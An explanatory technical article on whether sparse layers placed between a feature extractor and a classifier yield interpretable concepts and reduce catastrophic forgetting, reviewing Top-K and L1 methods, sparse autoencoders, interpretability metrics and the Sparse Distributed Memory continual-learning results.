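# Sparse layers between a feature extractor and a classifier: do they produce more interpretable higher-order concepts?

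## What the sparse layer is and what it is supposed to do

A neural network that sorts pictures into classes works in two stages. The feature extractor, usually many layers deep, turns the picture into a list of numbers called the embedding. The classifier, usually a single linear layer, turns the embedding into one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. A sparse layer sits between the two. It may have thousands of units, often more than there are numbers in the embedding, but only a small share of them are non-zero for any one picture.

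Researchers add a sparse layer between the feature extractor and the classifier in the hope that each unit will represent something a person can recognise, so that a short list of reasons can explain a decision. Many also hope it will reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new classes. Sparsity guarantees neither, because the layer's output can have few active units and still be impossible to interpret, and training can overwrite an interpretable output as easily as any other.

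### The network in symbols

Write $x$ for the picture, $f$ for the feature extractor, $h$ for the embedding, $z$ for the sparse code and $y$ for the class scores. Leaving out constant terms,

$$h = f(x), \qquad z = S(Wh), \qquad y = Vz.$$

The matrix $W$ computes one raw value per unit, the function $S$ sets most of those values to zero, and $V$ holds the weight from each unit to each class.

In an example with invented numbers, the extractor turns a photograph of a zebra into $h = (2, 1, -1)$. The sparse layer has five units, which someone has already inspected and named, and $S$ keeps the two largest values.

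| Unit | Row of $W$ | Raw value | Value in $z$ | Weight to zebra | Weight to horse | Weight to tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| hooves | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| grass | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| water | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| whiskers | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Zebra scores 3 + 2 = 5, tiger 3 − 2 = 1 and horse −3 + 2 = −1. The softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, gives zebra a probability of about 98%. The explanation is short because only stripes (3) and hooves (2) contributed to zebra's score.

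The names do not affect the scores, though. If the unit labelled "stripes" also fired for piano keyboards and bar codes, this photograph would get the same scores, but the explanation would be misleading.

### Three ways to silence most of the units

The oldest of the common methods is a penalty. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus the summed size of the activations, the L1 norm:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b),$$

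where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Counting the active units would be more direct, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets no signal from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose a unit should have the value $a$ and training minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$. The minimum lies at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the stripes unit drops from 3 to 2.5 although the stripes are plainly there.

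Top-K avoids shrinkage by ranking. With $a = Wh + b$,

$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The designer fixes $k$ in advance, which makes the sparsity exact but gives an image of a blank wall the same number of active units as an image of a crowded street. A variant called Batch Top-K keeps the $Bk$ largest values across a batch of $B$ inputs, so more complex images can use more units.

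A learned gate separates the question of whether a unit is on from the question of how strongly:

$$z_i = \mathbb{1}\left[(W_{\text{gate}}h + b_{\text{gate}})_i > 0\right] \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b)_i .$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. JumpReLU is simpler and passes $a_i$ unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold $\tau_i$, and outputs 0 otherwise. Its hard step also has no useful gradient, so training relies on a substitute. The choice among these rules may matter less than it seems. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared ReLU, Top-K and gated versions on image encoders and found little difference in classification.

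All of these produce activation sparsity, meaning few active units for a given input. Weight sparsity is a property of $V$: few non-zero connections from units to classes. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which describes a classifier that decides from scores for named concepts, obtains it with an elastic-net penalty on the last layer,

$$\min_{V,b} \sum_{n} L_{\text{ce}}(Vz^{(n)} + b,\; y^{(n)}) + \lambda\left[(1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\|V\|_F + \alpha\|V\|_{1,1}\right],$$

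where $L_{\text{ce}}$ is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, $z^{(n)}$ holds the concept scores for example $n$, and $y^{(n)}$ here is its correct label. The $\|V\|_{1,1}$ term sums the absolute weights and drives many of them to exactly zero. With $\alpha = 0.99$ and a suitable $\lambda$, each class kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights. The gain in readability is easy to see from the opposite case. *CI-CBM* (2026), a study of concept-based classifiers that learn classes in stages, includes a dense last layer for comparison. That layer still classified the example picture correctly, but it spread the credit so thinly that the leading concepts mattered less than all the minor ones together.

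Sparse weights do not guarantee sparse activations. If each of a thousand classes connects to 30 units, together they can easily use every unit in the layer. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) reports that each class relied on a few concepts, but the classifier as a whole used most of them until its designers added an input-dependent gate.

### Why ordinary units are hard to read

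People add a sparse layer because most of the numbers in $h$ don't have clear meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a unit in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such units are called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic.

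One explanation is superposition. An input may have more properties worth tracking, called features, than the network has units. In $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$. The network can therefore give each feature its own direction, spread over many units, with a little interference between features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this by training a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, which makes it worthwhile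 to store more of them.

The evidence from larger networks is less settled. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in language models as a hypothesis and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units appeared even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own.

If superposition is roughly right, the remedy is to find the hidden directions. Dictionary learning assumes that each embedding is a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a long list, the dictionary:

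$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad \text{with few non-zero } z_i .$$

Classical methods alternate between solving for the best sparse $z$ with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. A long vector can be recovered from a short one if the long one is sparse enough, though in general it can't. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition from compressed sensing theory: if at most $K$ of $N$ features are active, recovery needs on the order of $K\log(N/K)$ dimensions. For 10 active features out of 10,000, that is about 70, up to a constant factor.

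### Rebuilding the embedding or predicting the label

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a fast approximation to dictionary learning. Its encoder produces the code, its decoder turns the code back into an embedding, and the loss compares the two:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d,$$

$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary. Designers usually fix their length at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column to compensate, without setting any activations to zero. The code is usually larger than the embedding. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units to a layer of 512. Some units stop firing during training, and the team reset the weights of these dead units to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.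 The encoder is fast because it computes the code in a single pass, whereas the classical method searches for the best one, but Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that this simple encoder cannot reach optimal recovery.

The formulas for an SAE's encoder and for a sparse layer built into a classifier are almost the same, but the two are trained mainly for different things. The SAE is trained to rebuild $h$, without using labels. The built-in layer is trained to predict the label, so it need not preserve anything in $h$ that doesn't help with that. In the zebra example, the rows for stripes and hooves both have a zero in third place, so no mixture of those two directions can reproduce the −1 in the embedding. An SAE with these directions as its dictionary would have a squared error of at least 1, and training would change it to reduce that error. Training would barely change a built-in layer,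 because the classifier already gives zebra 98%.

The target also affects whether units become monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues tried the built-in route, and even trained language models with only one unit active at a time. This removes superposition, but the units stayed polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which four equally common and mutually exclusive features, A to D, each call for a different answer, and the network has one unit that is either on or off.

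If the unit fires only for A, the network assigns probability 1 to the right answer on a quarter of the inputs and splits its probability evenly among three answers on the rest, for an average cross-entropy of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the unit fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two answers, so the ambiguous unit gives a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Under squared error, with a target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, both arrangements have a loss of 0.5.

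Image classifiers also train on cross-entropy, so the argument should apply to them too, at least where the sparse layer is too small to give each useful feature its own unit. Sparsity alone is then no reason to expect clean units, though a built-in layer could still have them. Hybrids also exist. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) introduces one, ClassifSAE, which trains a Top-K autoencoder jointly with a classifier.

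### Why people expected it to work

The argument that sparse codes are readable starts from the observation that a large dataset may contain a huge range of concepts, but one picture or sentence contains only a handful. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknowns, uses this point to motivate the method. If an input has few causes, a code with few active units could match them one to one.

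In neuroscience, Barlow in 1961 and Field in 1994 had already proposed a similar idea, that brains encode the senses in sparse signals. Bricken (2025), in the thesis *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, gives the example of 10 neurons out of 10,000 encoding an image of a lion. In 1996 Olshausen and Field broke natural images down into sparse components that, according to Barez and colleagues, matched cell activity in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. Those components were edge-like patterns, however, which are much simpler than object parts or scenes.

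More direct support came from intrusion tests on word embeddings, in which people see several words that a unit responds to and one that it doesn't, and try to pick out the odd one. Klindt and colleagues report that annotators in a 2015 study by Faruqui and colleagues succeeded 57% of the time on the original embeddings and 71% on sparse versions. In a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues, precision rose from 46% to 92%. These are large effects, but both studies obtained their codes by decomposing word vectors, so they support the SAE's way of training more than the built-in layer's.

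The expectation that sparse layers reduce forgetting comes from a separate argument, which *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online* (2024) traces to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and French in 1991. New learning damages old learning because both use the same units, so codes that share fewer units should interfere less. Two random codes with 10 active units out of 10,000 share 0.01 units on average, while two with half the units active share 2,500. Bricken used this reasoning to build a sparse memory layer modelled on the cerebellum. The argument doesn't require the units to represent meaningful concepts, so a random sparse code would work as well.

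In real codes, unlike random ones, similar pictures activate similar units. *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding* argues that sparsity alone is not enough to prevent forgetting, because some overlap remains likely. In its experiments, forgetting persisted under ordinary gradient descent until only 40 of 9,000 entries were non-zero. Such extreme sparsity may also have drawbacks. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) cites older findings that sparsity can impair generalisation and the learning of new tasks. This is unsurprising, because networks also use shared units to apply old knowledge to new cases.

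### What would count as a higher-order concept

For the purpose of explanation, a concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in new examples. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information in a network, including units people have no words for. A higher-order concept, such as a hoof or a harbour scene, combines several simpler features, such as edges and patches of colour.

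The claim that a unit represents a higher-order concept becomes testable once an experimenter names the concept. The name should predict when the unit fires on images that weren't used to choose it. The unit should still fire when any single ingredient changes, so a hoof unit should fire for pale hooves as well as dark ones. It should also fire across several classes, or for a part or setting within one class, rather than just mark a single class. Finally, switching the unit off should move the class scores in the direction expected from the name, because a unit can track a concept that the classifier never uses.

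Olson and colleagues calculate part of this for concepts that group whole classes. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, sit at the bottom of WordNet, a tree of word meanings. Let $C$ be the set of classes that activate a unit, and find the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. Coverage is the size of $C$ divided by the number of ImageNet classes in that category, and height is the average distance up the tree from the classes to the category. A unit activated by three of the four species in a whale category has a coverage of 0.75. A single unrelated class can greatly reduce coverage, since the smallest category containing both whales and toasters is very large. A unit that detects stripes would also have low coverage, because the smallest category containing zebras and tigers includes many mammals without stripes.

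Another check is whether a general unit is active whenever a more specific unit below it is active. For example, a picture that activates "tennis racket" should also activate "tennis". Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set this requirement in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* and measure how often it holds as the conditional probability $P(\text{parent active} \mid \text{child active})$.

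A unit that merely copies the class label can score well on many of these measures while explaining little. In the example, a sixth unit might fire for every zebra and nothing else, with a single strong connection to the zebra score. It would be as selective as a unit can be, and its coverage would be a perfect 1, a flaw in the coverage measure that Olson and colleagues acknowledge. But it would explain only that the network answered "zebra" because it had detected a zebra. Such units probably form most easily in a sparse layer trained on labels and placed directly before the classifier.

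### How to measure meaning and forgetting

Class entropy measures how widely a unit's activity spreads over the classes. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, take the pictures that activate a unit most, add up its activation within each class, divide by the total to get a share $p_c$, and compute

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c .$$

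An entropy of zero means that all of a unit's activity falls in one class. A stripes unit split evenly between zebras and tigers has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so it scores worse than the label-copying unit even though it explains more. Among the readable units that Lim and colleagues examined, low entropy tended to indicate a specific class and higher entropy a shared style. Many rarely active units with high entropy had no discernible meaning. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses class purity, the share of a unit's activating examples that belong to its most common class, which also favours units that copy labels.

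The monosemanticity score needs no labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines it as the average similarity between pairs of pictures, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit. The similarity is computed with a separate pretrained encoder. The score favours units that respond to a narrow range of pictures. Grandien and colleagues use a lower score as a sign that a unit is more abstract, so a rising average could mean that units are cleaner or simply that they are more specific.

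Human ratings are the closest measure of interpretability. People may grade how coherent a unit's most strongly activating pictures are, take an intrusion test by picking the odd one out, or choose which of two new pictures the unit will respond to. Their answers depend on context. Klindt and colleagues give the example of apple, orange and android, where the odd one out is android if the theme is fruit and orange if the theme is operating systems.

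Researchers can also compare units with annotated concepts. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by XAI* (2022) describes one such method, Network Dissection. Researchers enlarge a unit's activation map to the size of the image and check how well it overlaps with regions that people have outlined and named. The match is objective, but the method can only find concepts that people have annotated.

For forgetting, the usual test is class-incremental learning. Classes arrive in groups, and after the last group the network must choose among all of them without being told which group a picture comes from. With ten equally common classes arriving in pairs, a network that remembers only the last pair scores at most 20%. Let $a_{s,t}$ be the accuracy on group $t$ after training on group $s$, and let $T$ be the number of groups. Average forgetting is then

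$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{s<T} a_{s,t} - a_{T,t}\right),$$

the mean drop from each earlier group's best accuracy to its final one. A network that never learned the earlier groups has nothing to lose and scores close to zero, so $F$ is only informative alongside the final accuracy.

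## A Top-K memory layer on a frozen image encoder

Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, built and tested a sparse layer between a frozen image encoder and a linear classifier. In the main experiments, only 10 of the layer's 1,000 or 10,000 units are active for any one picture. They wanted the layer to reduce forgetting, and it did. Most of their analysis of what individual units respond to is in an appendix, and the evidence there is much weaker than the evidence on forgetting.

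### How Sparse Distributed Memory writes and reads

The layer takes its design from Sparse Distributed Memory, a model of human memory that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988. The memory consists of many units, each with an address in the same space as the inputs and a storage vector that starts empty. Writing a pattern activates every unit whose address is close enough to the pattern and adds the pattern's value to each of their storage vectors. Reading activates the units whose addresses are near a query and adds up their storage vectors.

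For classification, the value is the label, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If $w_i$ is the address of unit $i$, $v_i$ its storage vector, $h^{(m)}$ the $m$-th stored pattern and $y^{(m)}$ its label, then

$$v_i = \sum_m \mathbb{1}\left[w_i \cdot h^{(m)} \ge c\right] y^{(m)}, \qquad y(h) = \sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[w_i \cdot h \ge c\right] v_i .$$

All addresses and patterns have length 1, so the product $w_i \cdot h$ is their cosine similarity, and $c$ is the threshold for being close enough.

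In an invented example, four units lie on a circle, and each responds to anything within 45° of its address. The memory stores a cat at 20° and a dog at 65°, then receives a query at 30°.

| Unit's address | Contents after the cat | Contents after the dog | Active for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | cat 1 | cat 1 | yes |
| 40° | cat 1 | cat 1, dog 1 | yes |
| 80° | empty | dog 1 | no |
| 180° | empty | empty | no |

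The two active units add up to 2 for cat and 1 for dog, so the answer is cat. The unit at 40° holds both animals, and nobody could tell from that unit alone which one it was for. Bricken and colleagues call this mixture a superposition of patterns. The memory still works because the answer comes from a sum over many units, but the mixture is a problem for anyone who wants each unit to have a single meaning.

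The unit at 180° never stores anything. Kanerva's addresses were random and fixed, and real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, so most units could end up like this one. To fix this, James Keeler proposed in 1988 activating the $k$ nearest units instead of all units within a fixed distance. The number of active units then stays the same wherever the addresses are, so the addresses can move towards the data.

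### Turning the memory into a network layer

Once the addresses can move, the memory is almost an ordinary network with one hidden layer. The addresses are the rows of $W$, and the storage vectors are the columns of $V$. Backpropagation, the standard way of training a network, replaces the write step. It corrects $V$ by the error in the class scores instead of adding each label directly. Bricken and colleagues call the result SDMLP, short for Sparse Distributed Memory multi-layer perceptron. It computes

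$$a = Wh, \qquad z_i = \max\left(0,\; a_i - a_{(k+1)}\right), \qquad y = Vz,$$

where $a_{(k+1)}$ is the $(k+1)$-th largest raw value.

Suppose four units have raw values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and $k = 2$. Subtracting the third-largest value, 0.6, and setting negative results to zero gives 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The usual Top-K rule keeps the two largest values unchanged and sets the rest to zero, which gives 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0.

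Both rules keep the same two units on, but the units learn at different rates. The correction to a unit's weights in $V$ is proportional to its activation, so the second unit learns a third as fast as the first with subtraction and almost as fast with masking. If the third raw value had been 0.69, subtraction would have left only 0.21 and 0.01. Subtraction shrinks activations in this way wherever many units have similar addresses. The team hypothesizes that the smaller corrections stop a new class from taking over more units than necessary. However, the network also learns each new task less well with subtraction, and masking was clearly more accurate in ordinary training on ImageNet.

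The remaining rules keep the competition between units fair. The embedding and each row of $W$ have length 1, so a unit can win only by pointing in the direction of the input, not by having large weights. The layer has no bias terms, because a unit with a large bias would win regardless of the input. Weights can't be negative, because the corresponding connections in the cerebellum, the brain region that the model resembles, only excite.

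Finally, $k$ starts at the full number of units and falls steadily to its target. With 1,000 units, a target of 10 and a schedule of 10 epochs (passes through the data), $k$ would fall by 99 per epoch. Every unit therefore moves towards the data before the competition begins. The team modelled this schedule on the neurotransmitter GABA, which excites neurons in young brains and later inhibits them.

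### The test

Training had three stages. The team first trained the extractor, a convolutional network called ConvMixer, to classify ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They then froze it and used its last layer to turn each image into an embedding of 256 numbers. In the second stage, they trained the sparse layer and a classifier on the ImageNet32 embeddings. In the third, they reset the classifier's weights and trained the sparse layer and classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

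The network trained on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in sequence, for 2,000 epochs each. The team chose such long training to encourage forgetting. They stored no earlier images for replay, and the final test was class-incremental. Results are averages over five random pairings of the classes.

The main competitors were methods that protect important weights in an ordinary network. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), penalises changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) gives the loss for learning task B after task A as

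$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2 .$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its value at the end of task A, and $F_i$ is its importance. EWC estimates $F_i$ from the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood, so a weight is important if a small change to it would have greatly changed the probability of the label. *Memory Aware Synapses* (2017), or MAS, measures how much a small change to the weight would alter the size of the network's output. Synaptic Intelligence, or SI, is a third such method.

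Bricken and colleagues worked to make these competing methods strong. In earlier tests on handwritten digits, a network trained with EWC had forgotten almost everything, with an accuracy of about 20%. The team found that the network was classifying each task perfectly, so the gradients EWC uses to identify important weights had vanished. They raised its accuracy to 63% by making the network's output less confident while measuring importance and by retuning the penalty.

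### A random layer that does better

The most informative competitor, the FlyModel, is also a sparse layer. *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies* (Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha, 2021) bases it on the circuit flies use to learn to associate smells with reward or punishment. In the fly, about 50 types of input neuron feed 2,000 Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell adds up about six randomly chosen inputs, and inhibition then silences all but the most active 5% of the cells.

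The FlyModel does the same with an embedding. Its first layer is a fixed random matrix of zeros and ones. Its second layer learns by increasing the weights from the active units to the correct class. All other weights stay the same, including those from the active units to the other classes, which Shen and colleagues call partial freezing. Training takes one pass through the data and doesn't use backpropagation.

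They also tested which part of the design prevents forgetting. Sparse codes helped most, and partly freezing the classifier also helped considerably. On a series of 20 classes of digits and clothing, the two versions with sparse codes had an average final accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.07 for the two with dense codes. Among the sparse versions, the one with a partly frozen classifier scored 0.75 and the one with an ordinary trained classifier scored 0.54. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, these two versions scored 0.41 and 0.21.

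Bricken and colleagues report these final accuracies on CIFAR-10. "All classes at once" is the same kind of network trained without splitting up the data. A dash means they give no figure for that size.

| Method | 10,000 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU layer | 0.21 | – |
| Plain Top-K, k = 10 | – | 0.29 |
| SI | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| EWC | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| MAS | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| SDMLP, k = 10 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
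| SDMLP, k = 1 | – | 0.70 |
| FlyModel | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| SDMLP with MAS | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| SDMLP with EWC | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| All classes at once | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The ordinary layer retained little beyond the last pair. SDMLP did far better, but it led MAS by only four points with 10,000 units, and it trailed both MAS and EWC with 1,000 units and $k = 10$. Combining SDMLP with EWC worked best. The two methods complement each other, since the sparse layer limits which units change and EWC limits which of those units' weights change.

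The FlyModel beat SDMLP by 11 points in the larger setting. Its units are random sums that training never adjusts, so there is no reason to expect them to match anything a person would recognise. The comparison probably favours the FlyModel somewhat, because it trained for one epoch per pair while the others trained for 2,000. Even so, the result shows that a sparse layer can resist forgetting without learning any concepts.

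Results on other data were mixed. On CIFAR-100 split into 50 pairs of classes, SDMLP with 10,000 units reached 0.43, above MAS (0.40) and EWC (0.16) but below the FlyModel (0.58). On handwritten digits without an extractor, it reached 0.53, below both EWC (0.67) and the FlyModel (0.91).

The extractor accounts for much of the accuracy on photographs. Without it, on CIFAR-10 pixels, SDMLP reached an accuracy of 0.42, and even a network that saw all the classes at once reached only 0.53. The second stage of training, on ImageNet32 embeddings, had mixed effects. Without that stage, SDMLP's accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.77 with 10,000 units but fell from 0.70 to 0.56 with 1,000 units and $k = 1$.

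### What the rules contribute

Plain Top-K scored 0.29 and SDMLP scored 0.63, although both had 1,000 units with 10 active. The difference therefore can't come from the number of active units. To find the cause, the team changed SDMLP one part at a time.

| Change to SDMLP with 1,000 units and k = 10 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 |
| Negative weights allowed | 0.57 |
| Momentum added to the optimiser | 0.54 |
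| Masking instead of subtraction | 0.38 |
| No gradual lowering of k | 0.35 |
| Adam optimiser | 0.23 |
| RMSProp optimiser | 0.20 |
| No scaling to length 1 | 0.20 |
| Bias terms in the sparse layer | 0.20 |
| Bias terms in the classifier | 0.20 |

The paper describes every component as necessary. That is fair for most of them, but allowing negative weights cost only six points.

The sparse layer needs scaling and no biases because otherwise a few units win almost every competition. A version without scaling had 13 such "greedy" units, which were active for all the tasks, so each new pair of classes overwrote them. A bias in the classifier causes a different problem. While the network trains on cats and trucks, for example, the classifier can reduce its errors by raising the scores of both classes for every input. Pictures from older classes then get the wrong label even if the sparse layer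 still separates them. Oddly, removing the classifier's bias helped only SDMLP and made no difference to the other methods.

In tests with 1,000 units, smaller values of $k$ reduced forgetting on CIFAR-10, but over most of the range they also lowered accuracy on ImageNet32. Bricken and colleagues suggest widening the layer instead of lowering $k$. Widening makes the code sparser without reducing the number of units that can contribute to an answer.

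### Dead units and stale momentum

Top-K layers easily produce dead units. Units that happen to start nearer to the data are selected, and training moves them closer still. Units that are never selected are never updated, so they stay where they are. In the team's analysis, 55% of the units in the plain Top-K network were dead. Dead units also worsen forgetting, because each new task has fewer units to use and overwrites more of those that hold older tasks.

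Gradually lowering $k$ prevents this by giving every unit some training first. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, and their designers usually revive units after they die. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, uses the same kind of reset as *Towards Monosemanticity*. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) counts a unit as dead once it has not been in the top $k$ for five million inputs. It then adds a loss computed from the 512 strongest dead units so that they receive a gradient again.

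Such remedies are riskier when classes arrive in sequence. A unit that responds only to frogs will be inactive throughout training on ships and trucks, so a rule based on recent activity would classify it as dead and erase it. *Episodic looking* (2026), which describes a design for learning from few examples with a Top-K memory, suggests that the weights of disused units could be re-initialised, which carries the same risk.

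The other cause of dead units that Bricken and colleagues identified is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Many optimisers use momentum, which means they move each weight according to a running average of past gradients. In a dense network this average stays up to date. In a sparse layer, a unit may be inactive for many batches while the old average keeps moving its weights in a direction that no current input supports. The team calls this stale momentum, and it can move a unit so far from the data that it is never again among the k most active.

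Optimisers that also rescale gradients cause a worse problem when the unit wakes up. RMSProp divides each gradient $g_t$ by the square root of a running average of squared gradients:

$$s_t = 0.99\, s_{t-1} + 0.01\, g_t^2, \qquad \text{step} \propto \frac{g_t}{\sqrt{s_t}} .$$

After a long run of zero gradients, $s_{t-1}$ is close to zero, so $s_t \approx 0.01\,g_t^2$ and the ratio is about $g_t/(0.1\,g_t) = 10$ for any positive gradient. In a toy test with gradients of 0.2, the team observed a ratio of 10, which is 50 times the gradient. Adam, which combines momentum with rescaling, gave 1, or five times the gradient.

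When the layer was trained on raw CIFAR-10 pixels, both optimisers kept producing dead units long after the competition had begun. On the ImageNet32 embeddings they left no dead units, but in the ablations they still ruined performance on the sequence of tasks. Gradient descent without momentum avoids the problem but requires more careful tuning of the learning rate.

### Whether the units mean anything

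The main evidence about the units is their class entropy. After training the networks on all five pairs, the team ran the CIFAR-10 training images through each network and counted how often each unit was active for each class. It then computed the entropy of each unit's counts and averaged across units, giving more weight to units that were active more often.

| Network | Average class entropy | Final accuracy |
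|---|---|---|
| SDMLP | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| SDMLP with masking | 1.36 | 0.35 |
| Plain Top-K | 1.48 | 0.29 |
| SDMLP without scaling | 1.96 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary ReLU layer | 2.25 | 0.21 |

SDMLP's accuracy is lower here than in the main results because these runs used momentum. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but it probably uses natural logarithms. The maximum for ten classes is then $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, and the ReLU units, which were active for almost every picture, come close to it. An average SDMLP unit is about as selective as one shared equally among $e^{0.99} \approx 2.7$ classes, compared with 4.4 classes for plain Top-K and 9.5 for ReLU.

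SDMLP's units were clearly more selective, and the more selective networks generally forgot less. Low entropy shows that a unit is selective for classes, which Bricken and colleagues take as a sign that it is not polysemantic. Units that merely copy a label therefore score best. The measure also can't distinguish a unit for wheels, active equally often for cars and trucks, from one active equally often for frogs and aeroplanes.

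The counts also put the ReLU network at a disadvantage. They record only whether a unit was on, so a unit that responds strongly to horses and weakly to everything else looks completely unselective. Comparing activation strengths might have narrowed the gap.

Less overlap between the classes' codes would also produce the relation between entropy and accuracy, even if no unit had a recognisable meaning.

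The other evidence is visual. In a network trained directly on CIFAR-10 pixels, each unit has one weight per pixel and colour, so its weights can be displayed as a picture. The team displayed a handful of randomly chosen units this way, and a bird, a frog and several deer and horses are visible. The weights of ordinary ReLU units are much harder to read. The team also found the three training pictures that most activated the frog unit, and its weights looked like a blend of similar frogs.

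Choosing the examples at random strengthens the result by ruling out a selection of only the best ones. But the pictures come from a network without a feature extractor. Behind the frozen ConvMixer, each unit's weights are 256 numbers that don't form an image, and the readable weights in the pixel network don't show that these units are readable too.

A blurred frog is also not quite the sort of concept people hope for, because the unit compares the whole picture with a template, pixel by pixel. The same frog moved to one side or facing the other way would match the template less well, but a unit for a higher-order concept such as "frog's eye" should still respond after such changes. We should expect some resemblance between weights and training pictures anyway, because the design pulls each unit's weights towards the inputs that activate it.

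No people rated the units, either in the pixel network or behind the extractor. The paper also contains no intrusion test, no attempt to predict a unit's responses from a name, and no comparison with annotated parts of images. It therefore leaves open whether the layer's units represent recognisable concepts when the layer sits between an extractor and a classifier.

### When the extractor learns too

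In all their successful experiments on embeddings, Bricken and colleagues froze the extractor before training the sparse layer. They also tried training the two together, with sparse layers either spread through the ConvMixer or placed at its end, but many units died and the networks failed to learn new classes without forgetting old ones.

The team thinks this probably happened because the embeddings kept changing. During training, a unit moves toward a group of similar embeddings. If the extractor is still changing, those embeddings move too, and a unit left behind stops winning and is no longer updated. Starting with a high $k$ helps less here because it is hard to choose when the competition should begin while the embeddings are still shifting. In some joint runs, the ban on negative weights also drove so many weights to zero that training failed.

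Joint training could work when forgetting was not an issue. With all of CIFAR-10 available at once, a ConvMixer ending in a sparse layer of 1,000 or 10,000 units matched one with a ReLU layer if $k$ was at least 250. Smaller values of $k$ gave lower accuracy and more dead units. On ImageNet32, which has 1,000 classes, even 2,500 active units out of 10,000 were too few. Both 250 and 2,500 are far above the 10 active units that worked well against forgetting.

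Freezing the extractor limits which concepts the layer can discover, because the layer can combine the extractor's existing directions but can't make it develop new ones. If the ConvMixer has discarded the difference between a hoof and a paw, no later unit can recover it.

### Later versions

Researchers have since extended the layer without solving this problem. *Distillation-Guided Structural Transfer for Continual Learning Beyond Sparse Distributed Memory* (Xue, Ran and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct successor. Before the network learns each new pair of classes, the method saves a copy of it as a teacher. An extra loss then keeps the network's class scores, and the activations of its most frequently used units, close to the teacher's during training. The extractor is again a frozen ConvMixer.

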